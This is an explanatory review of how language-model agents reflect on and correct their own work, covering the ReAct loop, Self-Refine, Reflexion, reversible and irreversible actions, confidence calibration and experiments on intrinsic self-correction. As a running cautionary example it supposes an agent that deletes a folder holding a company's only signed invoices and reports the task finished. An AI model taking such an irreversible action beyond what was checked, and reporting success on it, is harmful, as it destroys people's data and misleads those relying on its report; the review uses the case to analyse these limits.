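# Limits of reflection and self-correction in language-model agents: irreversible actions, high-stakes errors and unreliable confidence

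## What do reflection and self-correction mean for an agent that can act?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained to produce text, repeatedly calls tools, reads the results and chooses its next action. The tools can be a search engine, a command line, a customer database or an email account. Many developers add a step called reflection, in which the model examines its own output, plan or past actions. Reflection followed by a revision meant to remove an error is self-correction. Much of the early work on both dealt with text, where a new draft replaces a bad one and only a few seconds are lost. An agent that has emptied a folder or paid an invoice has changed something outside itself, and revising its output does not undo that change. Anyone relying on an agent's review of its own work therefore has to ask both whether the model finds its errors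 and what those errors have done by then.

### The agent loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop its usual form. The model alternates between a thought (text it writes to work out what to do), an action (a tool call, such as a command with its arguments, which the surrounding software carries out) and an observation (whatever the tool returns). The model chooses each step based on the context, which contains everything so far. A thought adds to the context, but only an action can change the outside environment.

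Commercial agents still work this way. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes them as "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop" and distinguishes them from workflows, in which code written in advance determines the steps.

Suppose a user asks an agent to free 50 GB on a server whose disk is nearly full. The agent lists the largest folders and finds that one named "exports-old" takes up 62 GB and has not changed in fourteen months. It writes a thought that the name and date suggest the files are leftovers. It deletes the folder, and the command returns no error. It checks the disk, sees that 71 GB are now free, and reports that the job is done. This sequence of thoughts, actions and observations is called a trajectory.

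Now suppose the folder held the finance team's only copy of last year's signed invoices. Nothing in the trajectory shows this. The loop itself provides some correction, since, as *SemaClaw* (2026) points out, an observation that contradicts the agent's expectation can redirect its next thought. But here every observation matched the expectation. The tool reported that the command had run, not whether it was the right command. In *Learning from Trials and Errors*, Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the feedback signal for their household robots, which shows that the robot grasped or placed the object but not that doing so helped with the task.

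### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Two methods from 2023 remain the standard reference points, and they differ in what they revise.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses a single model to write an answer, give feedback on it and revise it. After writing the first answer, the model receives the task and that answer, with a prompt asking for specific feedback that suggests a concrete change. For example, given a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, the model points out that the loop is slow and proposes the formula N(N+1)/2. The model then receives the task and all earlier drafts and feedback, and writes a new version. Feedback and revision repeat until the feedback contains a signal to stop, for at most four rounds.

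The gains depended heavily on the task. When GPT-4 wrote dialogue replies, the preference score rose from 25.4% for first drafts to 74.6% for refined ones. On mathematics problems, GPT-4 barely improved, from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute the small gain to a failure to spot errors. For 94% of the mathematics answers, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When the model was given outside information that an answer was wrong, the gain rose above five points.

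*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, revises the next attempt at a whole task. An actor, often a ReAct agent, attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the finished trajectory. A self-reflection model then uses the trajectory and score to write a lesson in plain language. The lesson goes into a memory that usually holds one to three lessons, and the actor tries again with them in its context, without any change to the model's weights.

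One of their examples comes from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, where the task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. In the first trial, the agent searched the drawers, found a mug on desk 1, picked it up, went to desk 2 and twice tried to switch on a lamp that was not there. The written lesson was that the lamp was on desk 1 and the agent should go there first. In the second trial, it went to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp.

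The environment was reset between trials, so the mug that the agent had picked up in the first trial was back on desk 1 at the start of the second. In these experiments, the agent reflected whenever it had repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. It then stored its lesson, reset the environment and tried again. Over twelve such trials it completed 130 of 134 tasks. The comparison agent got the same resets but wrote no lessons, so the first agent's advantage is fair evidence that the lessons helped. However, the 130 includes every task that the agent solved on any of twelve clean starts, and an agent working on the server with the missing invoices gets only one.

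Later work has mostly changed where the lesson is stored but still resets the environment. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) train reflection into the model itself. To build part of their training data, they find the first wrong step in a failed trajectory, restore the environment to a snapshot from just before that step, and let the model continue with a hint about what went wrong. They keep the continuations that complete the task and remove the hint. For failures that began with a bad plan, they restore the initial state instead. A later training stage does make the agent continue through simulated tool failures such as timeouts. In the restored examples, however, the effects of the wrong action are gone before recovery begins, so the model practises choosing a better action without having to repair the effects of the wrong one.

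### Where the feedback comes from

Self-correction is intrinsic when the model gets no new information from outside itself. External feedback is information the model did not generate. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) lists several sources of it, including code execution, proof assistants, search engines, known correct answers, people and stronger models. The distinction matters because intrinsic self-correction often fails, as *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reported for reasoning problems.

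A method called self-reflection may still depend on an external error signal. In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and found that every type of self-reflection they tried raised accuracy. But the models reflected only on questions they had got wrong, and they saw the correct answer while doing so (the experimenters then removed the answers from the written reflections). Since no model had to revisit a correct answer, the score could not fall. Even the simplest variant, in which the model learned only that it had been wrong, did better than the baseline. This is decent evidence that models can use a reliable error signal. It doesn't show that they can detect their own errors, because the experiment identified errors with an answer key, which an agent on a live server doesn't have.

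Programming tasks in *Reflexion* fall in between, because the model writes its own unit tests, short programs that check whether a function gives the expected output, and a computer runs them. The results are external, but they can be misleading if the model makes a mistake in the tests. On one set of Python problems, 16.3% of the solutions that passed the self-written tests were wrong, against 1.4% on another set. *Reflexion* scored 77.1% on the first set, below the 80.1% for plain GPT-4. Shinn and colleagues also tried removing the tests on 50 hard problems in the Rust language. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, reflection with tests 68%, and reflection without tests 52%, because the model could not tell when a program was already right and kept making harmful edits. With only 50 problems, each of these differences from GPT-4 alone amounts to four programs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

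For the disk-cleaning agent, rereading its own plan to delete "exports-old" would be intrinsic. Looking up which users had opened files in the folder, or asking the folder's owner, would add new information. Anthropic gives similar advice to users of its coding agent. Under a sample instruction file in its *Loop engineering*, even after a successful edit to a web page, the agent has to open the page, click the new button and check for errors before reporting the change as finished.

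### Before, during and after

An agent can reflect before an action, during a run once some results are in, or after the run has ended. The web-browsing agent in *Devil's Advocate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) does all three. Before each click, the model answers a question about what it should do if its chosen action is wrong, and it stores the alternatives. After each click, it compares the new page with the current subtask. If they do not match, it returns to the earlier page and takes a stored alternative. When the plan has failed and no alternatives remain, it reviews everything it did and writes a new plan.

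In the worked example, the agent looks for a picture frame among three orders from the same month. It opens one order, finds no frame, goes back and opens the next. Going back works because viewing an order changes nothing. But each "View Order" link on that page is next to a "Reorder" link, and returning to the previous address would not necessarily undo the effects of clicking "Reorder".

Other designs move reflection earlier. The agent in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) adapts *Reflexion* so that the evaluator scores the history after every action, and a zero score triggers a written plan immediately instead of at the end of the trial. In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) move the main review earlier still, to after the agent writes a plan but before it carries it out. They compare successful and failed runs of the same tasks and summarise the differences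 in a short list of recurrent planning errors, such as choosing an unsuitable tool or failing to check an answer against all the conditions in the request. A reviewer model then checks each new plan against the list. They justify this partly with the example of an agent that accidentally deletes an important file, where reflecting afterwards is too late. That argument seems logically right to me, but their experiments do not test it, because the benchmarks consist largely of finding and reading information, where a wrong step seldom destroys anything.

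A review done before an agent acts can still prevent harm, but it has the least evidence to go on. Hong and colleagues have their robot's model propose several actions and score each from 0 to 100 before the robot executes the best. They note that this scoring is based on imagined outcomes. A plausible action can still fail for physical reasons that the model did not foresee. Results that look good at first can also mislead, as when the robot puts an object into a convenient compartment and so blocks the only space that would fit a larger one. Their system therefore also judges each action after execution, and again later with hindsight.

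### What the agent can take back

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's situation into two layers. Internal state, which the paper calls epistemic state, covers the agent's context, memory and plans. Because it is data, software can always restore it to an earlier point. World state covers everything outside the agent that its actions change, such as files, payments and sent messages, and only some of it can be restored. Returning either layer to a saved earlier point is called a rollback. Rolling back only the internal state can make things worse. If the disk agent's context is rolled back to the moment before the deletion, it again lists a 62 GB folder that no longer exists.

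An action is irreversible when nobody can restore the earlier state of the world, or acceptably compensate for the change, with the means available. Compensation is a later action, such as a refund, that offsets an effect without restoring the earlier state. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes on this basis, but whether an action is reversible depends largely on the means available. The same delete command is reversible on a server with a complete, recent backup and irreversible on one without.

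Stakes are a separate matter. They are the size of the loss if the action is wrong, and they vary independently of whether anyone can undo it:

- Renaming a folder of old log files has low stakes and is reversible.
- Deleting those logs, when no copy exists and nobody reads them, is irreversible, and the stakes are still low.
- Changing the bank details of 400 employees on Monday has high stakes. If the database keeps earlier versions and the payment run is on Friday, it is also reversible, until Friday.
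- Deleting the only copy of the signed invoices has high stakes and is irreversible.

The payroll case shows why reversibility alone is thin comfort. Someone has to notice the error in time.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

An agent that could tell when it was likely to be wrong could stop and check in just those cases. A model's confidence is the probability of being right that it states, or that an observer infers from its outputs or internals. In *ReAct*, Yao and colleagues inferred confidence from outputs in a simple way. They sampled many answers to the same question, and if the most common answer made up less than half of the samples, the system searched Wikipedia instead of answering from memory.

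Whether such a rule works depends on two easily confused properties, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its observed rate of success, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. A common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

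Take ten folders, with invented numbers. For each, two agents state how confident they are that deleting it is safe.

| Folder | Safe to delete? | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | yes | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | yes | 80% | 95% |
| 4 | no | 80% | 85% |
| 5 | no | 80% | 85% |
| 6 | yes | 40% | 95% |
| 7 | yes | 40% | 95% |
| 8 | yes | 40% | 95% |
| 9 | no | 40% | 85% |
| 10 | no | 40% | 85% |

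Agent A's average confidence is 60%, and six of the ten folders are safe, so it is perfectly calibrated on average. But it rates five folders at 80% and five at 40%, and three in each group are safe. There are 24 ways to pair a safe folder with an unsafe one. Agent A rates the safe one higher in 6 pairs, lower in 6, and the same in 12. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (6 + 6)/24 = 0.5. If its operator lets it delete everything above 75% and ask about the rest, it deletes five folders, including two that were needed, which is no better than picking five at random would do on average.

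(An agent that stated 60% for every folder would be calibrated in a stricter sense, since its one confidence level matches its success rate exactly. Its AUROC would also be 0.5.)

Agent B is overconfident, with an average confidence of 91% against a success rate of 60%. But it gives every safe folder a higher confidence than every unsafe one, so its AUROC is 1. With a cut-off at 90%, it would delete the six safe folders and hold back the other four. The operator would have to know to set the cut-off there, because at 75% Agent B would delete all ten.

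## Can language models correct their own answers?

Question answering is the safest setting for self-correction, since nothing outside the conversation changes. Researchers can also count how many wrong answers a model corrects on review and how many right answers it spoils. In most experiments from 2023 and 2024, models that reviewed their answers without outside help spoiled at least as many as they corrected. Newer models do better, especially on problems where they can check an answer step by step, but the gains are uneven and often small.

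### The 2023 experiments

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* reports tests of four models on three sets of questions: GSM8K (school math word problems), CommonSenseQA (five-option questions on everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts, answered here from memory). After each model answered a question, a second prompt told it to review its answer and find problems, and a third told it to improve the answer based on those problems. The review and improvement steps were then repeated once. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 received a more balanced review prompt, which said that the answer could be correct or incorrect.

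In one problem, a host invites 16 friends, a quarter of whom won't come, and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest at $2 each. GPT-3.5 first answered $18 because it subtracted the four absent friends and then took three quarters of the remaining twelve, accounting for the absences twice. When it reviewed its work, it corrected the answer to $24. But on this set of problems, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

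The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the last column, the experimenters used the known answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

| Model | Questions | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | Stopped when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
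| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
| Llama-2 | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama-2 | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

No score ended higher than it began, except in the last column. GPT-3.5's score collapsed on CommonSenseQA, probably because the wrong options are often related to the question, so a model told to find a problem can easily find a reason to switch. The smaller drops are weaker evidence because the models other than GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per set (100 for HotpotQA). On a 200-question set, one question is worth half a point. When the review prompt was "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", GPT-4-Turbo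 finished one question below its starting score on both sets. The results are therefore good evidence that review did not help any of the four models, but they are good evidence of serious harm mainly for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA and for Llama-2.

The last column explains much of the earlier optimism, because several studies, including the question-answering experiments in *Reflexion*, had stopped the process in this way. The score then cannot fall, as in Renze and Guven's experiment. With multiple choice, a model that has to try again also knows that its last option was wrong. On CommonSenseQA, picking at random among the untried options would alone correct half of the errors within two rounds, raising GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%. The model actually reached 89.7%.

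Some other gains came from an incomplete first prompt. One *Self-Refine* task was to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt did not clearly require all of them, but the feedback step checked for missing ones, and coverage rose from 44% to 67%. When the 2023 experimenters put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and self-correction then lowered this to 75.1%.

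They also questioned comparisons between a single answer and a method that generates many. In one debate, three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticised one another's answers. After two rounds and nine responses in total, the copies scored 83.0% on GSM8K. Self-consistency, which takes the most common of several independent answers, scored 88.2% with nine answers.

### Can a model recognise a right answer?

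A model that cannot find the right answer might still recognise it, since checking is often easier than solving. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this with puzzles whose answers a short program can check without error. They call such a program a sound verifier.

The Game of 24 involves combining four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring involves colouring a set of points so that no two connected points share a colour. Blocksworld requires a plan for rearranging stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the names disguised. GPT-4 proposed an answer, checked it in response to a separate prompt, and received any criticism before its next attempt, for up to 15 rounds. The table shows how many of 100 puzzles of each type GPT-4 solved.

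| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 checks | Program checks, says only right or wrong | Program checks, GPT-4 gets no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

Self-correction went wrong in graph colouring because GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. It typically discarded a right answer and went on to a worse one. Its overall accuracy as a checker was still 72.4%, because most of the colourings it saw were wrong and it rejected those too. A checker can therefore be right most of the time and still be useless for deciding when to stop. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected only 15% of correct plans, and self-correction raised the number of puzzles solved from 40 to 55.

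In the last column, GPT-4 received the original prompt up to 15 times, with no criticism and no record of earlier attempts, and the program picked out a correct answer if one appeared. This kept most of the benefit of the more elaborate systems. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of feedback matters little compared with having many guesses and a reliable check. That seems too strong for Blocksworld, where the score rose from 60 to 87 when the program identified the first faulty step instead of only rejecting the plan. But the voting method that worked on school mathematics barely changed the scores here, because when most answers are wrong, the most common one is no better than a single guess.

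### Why results differ between question sets

Repeatedly asking a model to review its answer can hint that the answer is wrong. Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, tried to remove this hint. They had GPT-3.5 write four independent answers to each question, criticise each one separately, and then produce a final answer from all four answers and criticisms.

The method helped on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw out common misconceptions. An automatic score for how closely the answers matched reference answers rose from 66.8 to 72.8. When GPT-3.5 saw the four answers without the criticisms, the score was 60.7, so the criticisms seem to have contributed. On HotpotQA, the method lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 76.2%, according to a manual check of 1,000 answers. Without the criticisms, accuracy was 80.8%.

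Li and colleagues trace the difference to how often the first answers are right. To vary this, they mixed in answers to slightly altered versions of the HotpotQA questions, giving ten candidate answers per question. Reflection became harmful once about 20% of the candidates were right on easy questions, 30% on medium questions and 50% on hard ones. This is partly because there is nothing to correct when all ten candidates are right. But reflection also made GPT-3.5 less likely to choose the majority answer, which lowers accuracy when the majority is right.

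Users do not normally know what share of a model's answers are right, so Li and colleagues suggest asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Further reflection is unlikely to help if they do, but may be worth trying if they differ, especially on a hard question. Agreement is only a proxy for accuracy, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Li and colleagues also tried having GPT-4 estimate the share of right answers, but this worked poorly.

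### Were the prompts at fault?

In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) dispute the negative findings, arguing that the 2023 experiments used the wrong temperature and biased prompts.

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next piece of text. At zero, the model always takes the most likely one. If a model gives a 70% probability to the verdict that its answer is right, it will call the answer wrong in 30% of runs at a temperature of 1 and in none at zero. When Liu and colleagues raised the temperature, GPT-3.5 lost more accuracy during self-correction, while GPT-4 hardly changed. But temperature cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy, because *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* used a temperature of zero for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and their scores fell too.

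The evidence that the prompt's wording affects self-correction is stronger. In one example, the model was asked where to find a snake in tall grass and correctly chose "field". When told to find problems with this answer, it noted that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". When asked neutrally to verify whether the answer was the most appropriate one, it kept "field". Across CommonSenseQA, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 73.6% with the prompt to find problems, and rose to 84.6% with the neutral prompt.

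The neutral prompt produced gains on almost every set of questions, but most were tiny. Averaged over the sets, the four main models gained between 0.6 and 1.1 points. GPT-3.5 went from 75.92% to 76.00% on CommonSenseQA, a difference of one question out of 1,221. The results have no error bars. Some gains were larger. GPT-3.5 rose from 31% to 47% on HotpotQA, and a version of Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) rose from an average of 73.7% to 85.4%. But that version's first answers scored lower than those of a version with 3 billion parameters, which scored 80.6%. Something other than lack of ability, perhaps badly formatted answers, may have lowered the larger version's first score.

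In one of their smaller experiments, GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% when it had to answer without explaining its reasoning. A review in which it gave reasons before its verdict raised this to 75.92%, exactly what it scored when it reasoned step by step in the first place. This suggests that a second pass may often help by supplying reasoning the first answer lacked, without having to spot a specific error.

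The two papers' results are closer than their titles suggest. In both, self-correction with neutral wording changed the accuracy of GPT-4-class models by no more than about a point. A biased prompt can make self-correction look very harmful, but removing the bias mostly restores the original accuracy.

### Errors inserted into reasoning

Models can also correct themselves partway through an answer. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let a model write the first 100 tokens (about 75 words) of a solution and had another model insert an error. The first model then continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it.

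In one problem, for example, a worker earns $10 an hour, and 1.2 times as much for overtime. The inserted error changed 1.2 to 1.5. Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, continued with an overtime rate of $15. Without being prompted to look for a mistake, it then wrote that the problem gave 1.2 and corrected the rate to $12.

The models differed greatly in how often they recovered. On GSM8K, inserting an error lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model (one trained to work at length before answering), from 96.4% to 89.3%. Llama 3.3 fell from the same 96.4% to 43.1%. Three models with fewer than 30 billion parameters fell from around 90% to between 9% and 12%. Recovery was better on a set of harder competition problems, where R1 lost two points and Llama 3.3 fell from 75.0% to 52.2%.

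This is good evidence that some models can notice a contradiction and act on it. However, an inserted error is probably easier to catch than a natural one, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge. The problem still contained the figure 1.2, so the model could check the mistake against it. A model that has misread the problem may well repeat the misreading when it reviews its answer.

### Tests of newer models

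*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven correction methods on seven sets of about 100 questions each, covering general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Averaged over the models, *Self-Refine* raised scores on all six sets where it was used, including by 5.3 points on GSM8K and 6.7 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers specific questions to check its draft, raised scores on six of the seven sets and lowered the CommonSenseQA score by 1.4 points. *Reflexion* did badly without outside tools, lowering the GSM8K score by 18.8 points, but raised it by 3.4 points with them.

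The largest gains were on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where *Self-Refine* raised the average score from 18.6% to 40.7%. But these questions have four options, so random guessing should score 25%. The first answers scored below that, which suggests a problem such as unreadable output, and some of the 22-point gain may come from fixing it.

Counting corrections and new errors separately is more informative. On three of the harder sets, Chain-of-Verification corrected 40.8% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers and made 7.5% of its right answers wrong. GPT-4's checks on graph colouring were far less selective.

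Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models the same questions in multiple-choice and free-answer formats and allowed up to five rounds of review. With free answers, the first one or two rounds corrected many errors, but later rounds increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones as the text drifted away from the question. With multiple choice, the models rarely changed their answers, whether right or wrong. Accuracy did not climb steadily in either format, and most of the accuracy curves were flat after the first round or two.

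The stability with fixed options is surprising after GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonSenseQA, which also has fixed options. A likely reason is that Rahmani and colleagues only told the models to review their previous responses and give a final answer, without suggesting that anything was wrong. The models and questions also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the prompt, but this explanation fits the finding by Liu and colleagues about wording.

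The most favourable results come from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models at a temperature of zero on several kinds of task. One was the SAT puzzle, in which the model must find values for true-or-false variables that meet a list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false". Finding such values can be hard, but checking them only takes a pass through the list. Another task was answering multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level questions. The figures are percentages of all puzzles or questions.

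| Model | SAT: first → revised | HLE: first → revised | HLE: wrong to right | HLE: right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 9.5 → 12.5 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 for SAT, 2.5 for HLE) | 97.0 → 100 | 34.2 → 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

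On the SAT puzzles, the models seem to have been checking their answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about three quarters of its wrong answers and changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. If it had solved each puzzle again from scratch, with a success rate of 76%, it would almost certainly have failed some that it had solved before. No model went from a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles.

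On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by 2.5 points overall, but it abandoned more than three quarters of its correct first answers (8.5 of 11 points). Three of the other models also abandoned over half of theirs. Their scores still rose because so many first answers were wrong that they had far more to gain than to lose. Only the gains of DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were statistically significant. Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with asking the question again or taking a vote among several answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the model reviewing its work.

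They also had two other models rate how easily a solver could check an answer for each task type in BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Types with higher ratings tended to show larger gains (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Film recommendation, which was rated low on both ease of checking and the amount of reasoning required, was among the types where review did little or made things worse.

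Self-correction can make answers worse on tasks with no clear standard of correctness. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. On review, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved, so self-correction does not always fail on such tasks. Because Haiku changed nearly every clue, its review was plainly not separating clues that needed changing from those that did not.

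### Training models to correct themselves

All of these experiments asked a model to review its work without changing the model. Researchers have also trained models to correct themselves. SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024, teaches self-correction through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired outputs. S²R, from Ma and colleagues in 2025, also uses reinforcement learning, but teaches both checking and correcting.

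Reasoning models acquired similar habits less directly. DeepSeek rewarded an early version of R1 for outcomes that a program could verify, and the model began to re-examine its own work. Silver and colleagues found traces of the same behaviour in models without this training, including phrases such as "Wait a minute", and suggest that reinforcement learning amplifies an existing ability. But the habit can be fragile. QwQ, another reasoning model, solved 66.4% of the GSM8K problems when an error was inserted into its own reasoning, but only 24.0% when it had to continue from another model's text. R1 solved 87.0% in the second condition.

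The benchmark by Tie and colleagues includes models trained for correction, but it doesn't reliably show how much the training helped. It reports that a method called SuperCorrect raised accuracy on GSM8K by 27.6 points, to 84.3%. It measures this gain from a baseline of 56.8%, which it also uses for methods built on quite different models. An ordinary Qwen 2.5 model of the same size, with no correction training, scores 90.2% elsewhere in the benchmark. A fair test would compare the same model before and after training.

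A further round of prompting tends to add little when a model already reviews its reasoning before it answers. Tie and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model because its training drew on R1, stayed close to its starting scores on most tasks, but QwQ improved on most of them. In the tests by Stav and colleagues, Gemini Pro gained between 1.1 and 1.4 points on BBEH and HLE. It had little room to improve on BBEH, where it started above 80%, but the review hardly helped on HLE either, even though roughly two thirds of its first answers there were wrong.

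### Where the studies agree

Self-correction works best when the model can check an answer more reliably than it can produce one. Models can fail even at checks that are easy in principle. GPT-4, for example, rejected nearly all correct colourings of small graphs. Newer models fixed many wrong SAT answers and changed few correct ones to wrong ones. The practical test is to give the model a mix of known right and wrong answers and count how many of each it accepts.

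The studies also agree that review helps more when first answers are often wrong, and that most of the benefit comes in the first round or two. Neutral wording protects right answers but does not by itself enable a model to find wrong ones. A reliable external check helped in every puzzle Stechly and colleagues tried, even when the only feedback GPT-4 received was to try again.

Whether the disk-cleaning agent can safely delete "exports-old" is more like a CommonSenseQA question than a SAT puzzle. Nothing in the agent's context settles it, so on a second reading the agent can find a plausible reason for either answer.

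## Why do models miss their own errors, and when does another round help?

A model that reviews a wrong answer and leaves it wrong may not have detected the error, or may have detected it but been unable to fix it. A prompt to look again may be enough if the model missed the error, but a model that cannot fix it needs more ability or more information. Whether further rounds of review are worth running also depends on how often the model changes correct answers to wrong ones.

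### Finding an error and fixing it

Tyen and colleagues state their 2024 finding in their title, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*. Their dataset labels the first logical error in each step-by-step solution. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, also summarises the result as showing that the main bottleneck is detecting errors rather than correcting them.

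In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) measured these abilities separately. Three models answered 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, and Li kept only the wrong solutions. Each model then judged whether its solution was correct and, in a separate test, tried to correct it. In a third test, it guessed which step was wrong, then tried to correct the solution using that guess as a hint. All figures except the number of wrong solutions are percentages.

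| Model | First-answer accuracy | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Corrected | Corrected with hint | Corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0 | 30 | 56.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4 | 168 | 81.5 | 26.8 | 15.5 | 67.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4 | 148 | 10.1 | 29.1 | 12.8 | 60.8 |

In Li's test, Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions but corrected 29%. It could do this by solving a problem again without noticing its mistake. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong solutions and corrected about the same share as Haiku. But the test included no correct solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100% on recognition. GPT-3.5's higher score may partly reflect a tendency to label solutions wrong, even correct ones.

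Li concludes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat's corrections rose from 5 to 8. Bad guesses about where the error was may have sent the other two models to the wrong step. This is compatible with the finding by Tyen and colleagues, which concerns the error's actual location.

A model may fail to identify why its answer is wrong, even when told that it is wrong. Zhou gave Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, 100 HotpotQA questions it had failed on its first attempt. After each failure, the model had to choose one of five causes, such as reading the wrong paragraph or making a false inference. In 96 of the 100 first diagnoses, it chose the formatting of the answer. Some of these diagnoses may have been right, since the scoring was strict about exact wording. The model eventually solved 38% of the questions, compared with 50% when it could reflect in free text, but the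 difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) looks for errors that a model can correct but leaves alone. The test puts the same error in the user's message in one version and at the start of the model's own reply in the other, as if the model had just written it. The model then answers the message or continues the reply. In Tsui's example, the error was answering 3 when asked what 1 + 1 equals. The model corrected the user but let its own answer stand and ended the reply.

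Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 20% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The average blind spot across fourteen open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The table gives these models' average accuracy on three sets of problems. The last column shows their accuracy when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

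| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in own reply | Own reply plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| 1,313 GSM8K problems with inserted errors | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| 448 mathematics problems with errors from real model solutions | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word carries no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. The blind spot also appeared in Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model. On the trivial questions, it reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was the user's and 42.7% of the time when the error was its own.

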